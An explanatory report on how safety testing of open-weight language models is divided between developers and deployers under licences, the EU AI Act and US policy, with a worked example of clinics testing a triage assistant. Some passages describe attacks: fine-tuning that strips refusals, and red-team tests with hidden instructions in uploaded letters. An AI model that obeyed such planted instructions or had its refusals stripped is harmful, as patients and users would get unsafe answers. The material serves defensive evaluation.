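Model developers generally cannot enforce a model card's instruction to test again. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences generally do not refer to them. Describing a use as out of scope in a model card is therefore weaker than prohibiting it in a use policy.

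Use policies have legal problems, especially when a developer combines one with a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0, the most common licence in the study by Chae and colleagues, gives everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work. Its full list of conditions for redistribution does not include following a separate use policy. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source also rules out restrictions on particular fields of use. A developer that adds a list of forbidden uses is therefore trying to withdraw some of the rights the licence has already granted.

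People who download the model may also never have agreed to the policy. An open-source licence works without their agreement because it only grants permission, but a policy that restricts them generally needs their consent, or at least proper notice. Chae and colleagues, citing the 2014 appeal court decision *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*, write that US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

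Alibaba applies its *Usage Policy* to its open-source models and treats use as consent, but Qwen's model cards do not mention the policy and most Qwen models come with an Apache licence. The policy's penalties include warnings, content removal and account restrictions. These make sense for a hosted service, but a company running Qwen on its own servers has no account for Alibaba to restrict.

The policy also tells users not to try to bypass a model's safeguards. Read literally, this would forbid a bank from trying jailbreaks on its own chatbot before launch, even though any serious safety test includes them.

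Even when a use policy is binding, the model's developer is unlikely to notice violations because, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out, nobody has a complete record of where open models are used.

Meta avoids some of these problems by using its own licence. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow the acceptable use policy, and its full text appears on the download page, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (Meta, 2025). People who redistribute Llama must keep an attribution notice, and the names of models built from it must begin with "Llama". These rules preserve some information about which model a derivative came from.

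But Meta's licence may also be hard to enforce against someone who gets the weights from a third party. Copyright usually requires a human author. Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify because an automated training process produces them, although no court has settled the question. If they are right, Meta would have to rely more on contract law, and contracts mainly bind the people who accepted them.

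Several developers have moved towards permissive licences. The Decoder reports that Gemma 4 was the first Gemma release under Apache 2.0, after earlier versions under a more restrictive Google licence. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to some earlier models but released V4 under the MIT licence. In August 2026, however, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but put limits in the licence for a much larger model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

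Chae and colleagues propose revising Apache 2.0 to include a use policy, cover a model's outputs and training data, and require people to pass on the model card. This would remove the conflict between policy and licence, but the revised licence would no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Because developers would still have trouble detecting violations, Chae and colleagues also want platforms to make people acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, and to remove models repeatedly linked to misuse.

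Model cards, licences and use policies do not make downstream developers test their products. A use policy mainly lists forbidden uses, and a company can avoid all of them without testing anything. A duty to test has to come from elsewhere, such as legislation or a contract with a customer.

### Whether the transfer is fair

The best argument for leaving the final tests to deployers is that only they can do them. Only a pharmacy that deploys a chatbot, for example, knows what its customers ask, which records the chatbot can open and when a pharmacist will check an answer. The pharmacy can fix the problems it finds by rewriting the system prompt, removing a tool or cancelling the launch. It also earns money from the product, while the model's developer may earn nothing from a free download.

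The pharmacy knows its customers, but it did not choose the model's training data and usually can't inspect it. It may have nobody who can design a safety test, and no budget for reading thousands of answers about medicines. Even among the software developers in Mozilla's survey, 18% named the difficulty of evaluating or comparing open models as an obstacle.

Supporters of the transfer can reply that a company unable to test a medical chatbot should not launch one, and could hire a specialist or buy a hosted service instead. They can add that some developers provide help, such as Meta's free guard models. This reply is convincing for medical advice, where mistakes can kill people. It is less convincing for a village library that wants a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, since the library can't afford a specialist and its chatbot could do little harm.

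The instruction also sets no minimum standard. Meta tells developers to do safety testing suited to their application, but the Llama 4 card does not specify how many prompts to use, what failure rate is acceptable or who should check the answers. Someone who tried only ten questions could claim to have followed it. No single number would suit both the library and the pharmacy, but a model developer could still give examples for a few common products, or state the least testing it would accept before any public launch.

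Leaving all safety testing to deployers is also wasteful. Suppose a basic check for harmful answers takes five working days and 1,000 companies use the same unmodified weights with similar settings. If each company runs the check, they spend 5,000 working days in total. The developer could run it once and publish the results. Companies that fine-tune the model would still have to repeat the check, but they could compare their results with the developer's.

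Another objection is that demanding more from developers could discourage small teams from releasing models. Chae and colleagues reply that voluntary standards can be looser for low-risk models, and that weak standards may lead governments to impose stricter rules. The burden also depends on what people ask developers to provide. A developer that has already run safety tests can write down its methods and failures with little effort, and one that has run none can say so in a sentence.

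Deployers could solve the problem themselves by choosing well-documented models. Downloads show no link to keywords, which suggests that few do so, although keyword counts are weak evidence about documentation and downloads are weak evidence about deployment. Price and ability probably matter more to most deployers.

It therefore seems fair for developers to run the tests that would be much the same for everyone, and for deployers to run those that depend on their own customers and tools. Meta's instruction fits this division reasonably well where its card describes what the company tested, but less well where the card leaves out the scores. DeepSeek's card for V4 gives the pharmacy nothing it can use for its own safety tests. Before testing questions about doses, the pharmacy has to find out, from its own tests or other people's, how the model responds to plainly harmful requests.

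## What the law asks of developers and deployers

The European Union has detailed rules on who must test an AI model or product, although many of the rules for products do not apply yet. In the United States, no federal law requires a developer to test a general-purpose model before publishing its weights. The federal government offers voluntary reviews, California makes some large developers disclose how they assess risk, and people who suffer harm can sue.

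### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, who is usually the developer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computation its training took.

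A company that uploads weights to a public repository in the course of its business places the model on the EU market, even if the download is free and the company is based outside the EU. The company, not the repository, is the provider. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company becomes the model's provider.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the basic duties. A provider must:

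- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

A provider therefore has to record its tests, but Article 53 does not specify which safety tests to run.

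The first two duties do not apply to an open-source model unless it poses systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include a ban on commercial use and a requirement that companies with many users get an extra licence. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, so Meta probably cannot rely on the exemption for Llama 4. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences have no such terms.

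The EU reasons that open models help research and the economy, and are already transparent if the developer publishes all this. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that the other two duties remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. Nor does it necessarily reveal much about safety tests. A pharmacy that downloads a model can inspect billions of weights without learning which harmful requests the developer tried, and the exemption removes the duty that would have helped the pharmacy most.

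### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to a model that poses systemic risk, which is a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate others.

Article 55 (reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page) requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. This is the only part of the Act that requires general safety testing of a model before anyone knows how people will use it.

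Computation is a rough guide to danger. A common estimate for language models is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Moonshot AI reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion of its parameters active for each token. Those figures imply about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Yet Kimi K2 was competitive with OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology tests. Unless the Commission designates a model below the threshold, its developer has no duty under Article 55 to test it. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Meta's figure.

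The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on these duties, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

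If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

Guo and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B shows how far below the line a harmful change can be. They went through 100 harmless examples five times. Suppose each example was 200 tokens long. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, and both stages involved the same number of parameters, so it is enough to compare the tokens:

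tokens in the fine-tuning = 100 × 5 × 200 = 100,000

one third of the original tokens = 15 trillion / 3 = 5 trillion

The fine-tuning used about one 50-millionth of the computation needed to reach the threshold, yet the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Quantisation and merging, which need little or no training, can also change a model's refusals.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so the European Commission could still argue that a smaller modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass one third. Few companies would conclude from this that a small fine-tune could make them providers. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

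There are good reasons to set the threshold high. With a low one, thousands of small companies could count as providers just because they taught a model their product names. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same training data takes more computation on a larger model, and because it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. It expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

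Lowering the threshold would not produce many more safety tests. A modifier who crosses it has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original model had systemic risk. Modifiers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the full duties, including evaluation. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. This suggests the original provider should consider smaller, foreseeable changes in its own assessment, which would be a legal argument for worst-case fine-tuning tests.

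### High-risk products

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products built on models. A company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model and launches it under its own name is normally the provider of that system, even though someone else provides the model.

The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or sort emergency patients by urgency, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Under Article 9, the provider must test a high-risk system before launch, using measures and probability thresholds that it chose in advance to suit the system's purpose. A hospital that built its own emergency triage system on Inkling would therefore have to decide what error rate was acceptable and then test the system against it.

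A company can also become the provider of a system it did not build. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if the company puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If a hospital bought a general office assistant and used it to sort emergency patients, the hospital would take on the provider's duties, including testing.

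The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, requires the original provider of such a system to help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

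The supplier of a model must also have a written agreement with the provider of any high-risk system that uses it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. People who publish open-source tools and components are exempt, but the exemption explicitly excludes general-purpose models. Under a literal reading of the rule, Alibaba would need a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on Qwen, although it does not know who most of them are. The July amendments also made breaches of this rule punishable by fines.

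It is hard to see how that would work for a free download, or how it fits with Article 53, which exempts many of the same developers from informing the companies that build on their models. The Commission may clarify this. The Brussels think tank CERRE reported in June, in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on supply-chain responsibilities and substantial modification.

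Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and report serious incidents. They do not have to repeat the provider's tests before launch. A hospital that buys a finished triage system could therefore comply without testing it on its own patients. However, some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

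None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were unprepared.

Systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules until someone significantly changes their design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could run for years without the tests that an identical tool launched two months later would need. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

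### A new ban that depends on safeguards

From 2 December 2026, one of the July amendments bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

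The ban applies regardless of how much computation was used in training or whether a system is high-risk. The regulation's introductory text calls for safeguards that "demonstrably prevent" this material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of it, which a provider would find hard to demonstrate without testing. The text also notes that legitimate testing can involve generating child sexual abuse material, and the ban allows such testing where national law provides a defence.

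Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how they distribute the system, and the regulation gives open-source releases as an example. This is sensible, since providers cannot repair copies on other people's computers. But the regulation does not define "significant technical modification". If a short fine-tune that removes a model's refusals counts as significant, a provider could meet the requirement with safeguards that anyone can remove in an afternoon.

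### Voluntary review in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, who can use the early access to protect critical infrastructure.

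BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval for publishing a model. The NSA's threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it could miss a model with extensive knowledge of biological weapons.

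The White House justified the order by saying that advanced AI raises new national security concerns, but it refused to hold back innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) calls even this voluntary scheme a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Three people familiar with the policy told reporters that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gives a similar account in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It adds that only closed American models with leading hacking abilities would be reviewed, and that open-weight models might be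 reviewed later if their abilities improved sharply.

Neither article quotes an official reason for the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the administration as trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the AI race to China. They note that open models do not yet match the best American models. On this view, reviewing open models would delay companies that compete with Chinese developers and bring little security benefit.

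The objection to exempting open-weight models is that the NSA's threshold would already leave out weaker ones, so the exemption would affect only models capable enough to cross it. Advance warning would be most useful for those models because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. The leading open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the exemption could soon matter in practice. Ending it later would help only if the government did so before the release of the first open model that crossed the threshold.

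The government can still test open-weight models despite the exemption, because it can download them like anyone else. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, but published its results a month after the weights came out. Extending the framework might not have changed the timing, because a Chinese developer could have declined to take part.

### California's disclosure law

California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Chae and colleagues point out that, like the EU's rules, it requires most safety disclosures only for models above a computing threshold. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's but not California's.

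The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons that could kill more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

The law covers open-weight releases because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. But it lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. It would make a large developer explain how it tested whether its model helps with biological weapons, without requiring any test of how the model answers questions about medicine doses.

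### What liability adds

Even where no law requires testing, the risk of having to pay compensation can give a company a reason to test. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told people, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

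The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the damages were only about 650 Canadian dollars, but the reasoning would apply to many chatbots. A pharmacy that had tested its chatbot on 3,000 questions about doses could use the results as evidence of reasonable care, while one that had ignored a model card's advice to test would find it harder to show that care.

The model developer's legal position is less certain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a chatbot app. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the app's maker. It also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on either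 company's liability.

Under the usual American rule, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in designing it into a product that was defective. A developer that only publishes weights takes no part in designing a pharmacy's chatbot, so an injured customer would have to show that the model itself was defective. That is difficult if the model gives safe answers with one system prompt and dangerous ones with another. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences also disclaim liability, although a customer who never accepted the licence would have a good argument that the disclaimer does not apply.

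The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption protects a company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its paid services.

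The one-third threshold does not protect a company from liability, because the European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law. A company whose fine-tuning used a 50-millionth of that computation could still have to pay for the harm its product caused.

Liability is a weak substitute for a duty to test. It applies only after someone has suffered harm, and few people will sue over a small loss. A claim is also of little use against someone who uploaded a faulty derivative model anonymously.

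### Where nobody has to test

The table shows the main duties to test for general safety. It leaves out the EU's ban on abusive sexual material and the rules for particular industries. "Shop chatbot" means an ordinary customer-service product that is not high-risk.

| Model and use | Duty to test the model | Duty to test the product |
|---|---|---|
| EU, open model without systemic risk, shop chatbot | None | None |
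| EU, open model without systemic risk, screening job applicants | None | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU, open model with systemic risk, shop chatbot | Yes, for systemic risks | None |
| US, any open model, shop chatbot | No federal duty; California requires disclosures for the largest models | No general federal duty |

Much everyday use of open-weight models falls in the first and last rows. Fine-tuning widens the gap because a company that fine-tunes a model below the one-third threshold does not have to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, even if the original developer had to test it for systemic risks.

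This is reasonable for many products, such as a library chatbot that might give the wrong opening hours. The pharmacy's chatbot is a harder case, because under EU law a product's category depends largely on the purpose its provider states. If the pharmacy offers the chatbot as a tool for recommending treatment, the chatbot may be a medical device and, from August 2028, a high-risk system. If the pharmacy offers it as customer service, the pharmacy may have no duty to test its answers about doses, even if a fifth of customers ask about them.

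## How a deployer tests a model for one use

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes three steps. The deployer chooses the risks and sets pass marks, runs the tests, and then decides whether the results are good enough.

Suppose a group of clinics in Lisbon wants a Portuguese chat assistant to book appointments and tell patients with symptoms how urgently they need care. The clinics fine-tune an open-weight model on old conversations, then compress its weights to four bits each so that it can run on their own server. They expect 1,000 conversations a day, of which 700 will be bookings, 200 will be general questions and 100 will mention symptoms. They expect ten of those 100 to describe an emergency.

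### Harms and pass marks

The clinics first list what could go wrong and how often they could accept it.

| Harm | Conversations at risk each day | Tolerable failure rate | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling someone with an emergency to wait for an appointment | 10 | 0.1% | About 4 a year |
| Sending someone with minor symptoms to hospital | 90 | 5% | 4 or 5 a day |
| Booking the wrong appointment | 700 | 3% | 21 a day |

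Four missed emergencies a year would be an improvement if the clinics' receptionists now miss one in 500, or about seven a year. IMDA suggests comparing the product with human performance when there is no obvious absolute standard. It also suggests comparing it with its underlying model, similar products or its own previous version.

For the worst failures, such as illegal content or dangerous answers about self-harm, IMDA recommends passing a model only if it has no failures in the test. This is sensible, but 200 prompts without a failure still leave an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate.

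Some harms are easier to prevent than to measure. If the booking software returns only the records of the patient who has logged in, no prompt can make the model reveal another patient's records. The clinics could also pass every conversation that mentions symptoms to a nurse. They would then only need to test whether the assistant recognises symptoms, which is simpler than judging how urgent they are.

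IMDA advises setting pass marks before the test so that nobody changes them to fit the results, although it allows later changes with a good reason. It describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies with a default pass mark of 95% safe answers. That would allow 80 unsafe answers to its 1,600 prompts, but even one high-stakes failure requires an investigation.

### Finding realistic test conversations

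The best test cases come from real patients. A year of the clinics' phone calls would include about 3,650 emergencies. A nurse could read each transcript, with the names removed, and write down what the assistant should have said. At two minutes each, 3,000 transcripts would take 100 hours.

Old phone calls are still an imperfect match, because people don't type the way they speak. The clinics can add typed messages from a small pilot in which staff check every answer. They also need messages from both Portuguese and Brazilian patients. In Portugal, "constipado" usually means having a cold, while many Brazilians would read it as constipated. The assistant must also tell patients to call 112, Portugal's emergency number, and not 192, Brazil's ambulance number. A general safety benchmark translated into Portuguese would probably miss both problems.

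Finding good test data is hard for other deployers too. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI products with 16 specialist testing firms. Thirteen of the 17 called finding suitable test data a major challenge. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one firm worked with the airport to invent types of traveller, then used a language model to generate large numbers of questions they might ask. This method can produce unusual cases, but many of the questions will be similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of real ones.

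The clinics also need testers to attack the assistant. These testers might pose as another patient, hide instructions in an uploaded referral letter, or pester the assistant until it gives them an urgent appointment. In the pilot, the company Advai improved its attacks on a fact-checking service by learning how the service passed work from one step to the next. The clinics should report the results of these attacks separately, because they do not show how often ordinary patients will have a problem.

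### How many conversations to test

The clinics need about 3,000 emergency conversations without a failure to put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, using the rule of three. If the assistant fails once in those conversations, the bound rises to 0.16% and the assistant does not pass.

A good assistant can easily have one unlucky failure. The clinics can allow for this by planning a larger test.

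| Failures allowed | Conversations needed for a 0.1% bound | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |

An assistant that misses one emergency in 5,000 misses only a fifth as many as the target allows, yet it would fail the smallest test almost half the time. The clinics have only about 3,650 real emergencies from the past year, so a larger test would need older calls or another clinic's data.

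The deployer has to choose the number of test conversations in advance. Suppose they plan for 3,000, see one failure, and then extend the test to 4,750, hoping to see no more. An assistant that really misses 0.1% of emergencies would have nearly an 8% chance of passing rather than 5%. If they fix the failure instead, they should test the changed assistant on new conversations.

IMDA's guide suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. These numbers are enough to find common faults, but after 50 prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 5.8%. The guide also wrongly says that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, repeating a figure from a guest article in the pilot report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%, and reaching 99.99% takes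 about 92,000 prompts.

### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

Nurses cannot read every answer each time the clinics change something, so another language model does most of the scoring. Suppose it misses 10% of failures. If it finds none in 3,000 emergency conversations, the upper bound is

0.1% / 0.9 ≈ 0.11%

The clinics would need about 3,330 conversations to bring the bound back to 0.1%. If the scorer finds one failure in the 3,000 conversations, the bound is about 0.18%.

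A scorer can also raise false alarms, which matter more for common errors. Suppose it flags 56 of 2,000 bookings, or 2.8%, as wrong. That is just under the clinics' 3% limit. Correcting only for the missed failures gives 3.1%, which is over the limit. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction, originally from medical screening, that covers both kinds of mistake. Written in terms of failures, it is

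true failure rate ≈ (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of real failures that the scorer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. If the scorer catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of correct bookings, the estimate is

(2.8% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) ≈ 2.0%

The clinics have to measure those two rates themselves by comparing the scorer's verdicts with people's. If they do this on 100 wrong bookings and 100 correct ones, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to about 4%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because one false alarm in 100 is too few to measure it well. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports a worse case of the same problem. In its chatbot comparisons, this correction gave intervals that averaged 76–96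 percentage points wide, while another method's averaged 35–44.

The clinics can estimate the failure rate better by having someone read the 56 flagged bookings, which takes a few hours. If 36 are wrong, there were probably about 40 failures in total, or 2.0%, because the scorer catches 90% of them. The interval is then roughly 1.4–2.8%, and the booking assistant passes. This estimate still assumes that the wrong bookings used to measure the catch rate resemble the ones the assistant makes.

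People should check other automated steps the same way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out clearly harmful prompts for their safety tests, then checked 100 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 78.

### Comparing the new model with its parent

The clinics should run the unmodified model on the same conversations, with the same system prompt and settings. If they also test the fine-tuned model before compression, they can see which of their two changes caused any difference.

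Testing both models on the same conversations makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the parent makes mistakes in 30 of 1,000 conversations about symptoms and the clinics' version makes mistakes in 42. If each model were tested on a separate set of conversations, two equally good models would show a gap this large about 15% of the time. But suppose they were tested on the same set, and both made mistakes in the same 25 conversations. Then only the parent got five others wrong, and only the clinics' version got another 17 wrong. Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time, so the clinics have probably made the model worse.

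The clinics could still use the new version despite this, since it might be much better at booking. But they would have reason to look at the 17 conversations and perhaps add triage examples to the training data.

### Adding a guard model and testing the whole system

Meta's Llama Guard 4 checks users' messages and a model's answers for 14 kinds of unsafe content. NVIDIA, which also distributes it, republishes results from Meta's own tests of how well it screens answers. In English, it caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages, including Portuguese, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%.

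Suppose 0.2% of the assistant's answers to distressed patients encourage self-harm, and the clinics want to get this below 0.1%. The English result suggests that the guard model would reduce it to 0.06%. If theguard model performed at its average for the other languages, the figure would be 0.11%, which is still too high. Its performance in Portuguese could be better or worse than that average, so the clinics have to measure it.

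A guard model can also block answers the product needs to give. One of Llama Guard 4's categories is specialised medical advice, so it might stop the assistant from telling a patient to go to hospital. A guard model that checks only the answer would also miss the danger in telling a patient who has just described a heart attack "I've booked you in for Thursday", because the reply looks harmless on its own.

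The clinics therefore need to run their full set of tests with the guard model on, since patients will use the system that way. IMDA also recommends switching off one component at a time. This would show the clinics how much they depend on the guard model, and whether it blocks good answers.

They should check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a test at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where an AI tool extracted eight facts from each patient's colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommended when to repeat the examination. Sometimes the recommendation was right even though the tool had got a fact wrong. The same error might have led to the wrong recommendation for another patient. The clinics' assistant could also give the right advice after misreading a symptom, and a test of the final answers alone would count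 that as a success.

### Launching in stages

The clinics can first run the assistant alongside their staff without acting on its output. In Britain's AI Airlock, a programme for testing medical AI, products worked alongside doctors on real, anonymised patient data, but nobody used their output to make decisions about patients (*AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*).

A month of this would give the clinics about 300 emergencies. Even if the assistant failed on none of them, the clinics could only put an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate, so the month's results cannot replace the test on 3,000 old calls. But they do show how the assistant handles new messages typed by real patients, and whether staff notice when it is wrong.

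In the next stage, the assistant could take live bookings at one clinic, while a nurse still handles anyone who mentions symptoms. The clinics could then introduce it at more sites, and let it give advice about urgency only in the last stage. At each stage they need a rule for stopping, such as one missed emergency or more than 35 wrong bookings in a day, and someone with the authority to switch the assistant off.

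### Monitoring and re-testing

After launch, monitoring works much better for common failures than for rare ones. If the assistant gets 2% of bookings wrong, it makes about 14 errors a day. If a software update doubles that to 28, the clinics should notice within a day or two, because patients will complain.

At the tolerable rate for missed emergencies, the assistant would miss one about every 100 days. If a change tripled that rate, it would miss one about every 33 days, and it could take months to be sure anything was wrong. The clinics may not learn about a missed emergency if the patient goes to hospital without telling them. Reading a random 10% of conversations would catch only a tenth of these failures, so it would be better for a nurse to read all 100 daily conversations about symptoms.

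Even if the clinics don't change the model, their patients, doctors and prices will change, and medical guidance may too. IMDA recommends regularly rerunning a small part of the original test, adding test cases when users report unexpected problems, and repeating the full test after significant changes, such as a new model or system prompt. A check with 300 emergency conversations can reveal serious damage, but it is too small to confirm the 0.1% bound.

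Repeating the full test should take much less work than running it the first time, since the nurse has already written down the correct responses. The clinics risk gradually adjusting the assistant to pass those particular conversations. They can avoid this by adding new conversations from the logs and keeping some out of training and system prompt changes.

### What deployers do in practice

Few deployers seem to test this thoroughly. In the Singapore pilot, most testers used a few hundred test cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50–100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The clinics would need 100 hours just to label their emergency calls.

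The test at Changi General Hospital covered about 100 sets of reports and took around 30 hours. The testers concluded that 100 documents were too few to reflect how much such reports vary, and gave 1,000 as an example of how many might be needed to estimate accuracy properly. Even if the model made no errors on 100 documents, the upper bound on its error rate would be 3%.

AI Verify Foundation reports that testers seldom used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in products for the public. They more often wrote tests for the particular product or simulated unusual situations. Most used language models to score answers, and most also had people review at least some of the answers. The organisers deliberately did not ask for the test results, so the pilot does not show how many products had serious faults or whether testing made them safer. The participants had also agreed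 to let an outside firm test their products, so they probably take testing more seriously than most companies. Singapore has run the scheme as a permanent programme since July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) looked at companies that run AI agents. In its survey, 39% compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human workers, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. In its case studies, 75% of teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B testing (comparing results from users given different versions). That may be acceptable for an agent that drafts marketing emails, but the clinics would discover missed emergencies only after they had happened to real patients.

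*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites earlier research in which 71% of practitioners trusted manual inspection more than automated scoring, while 54% believed in using as many measures as possible despite knowing their limits. It also notes that less is known about start-ups, self-employed developers and others with no specialist support, although they may need the most help.

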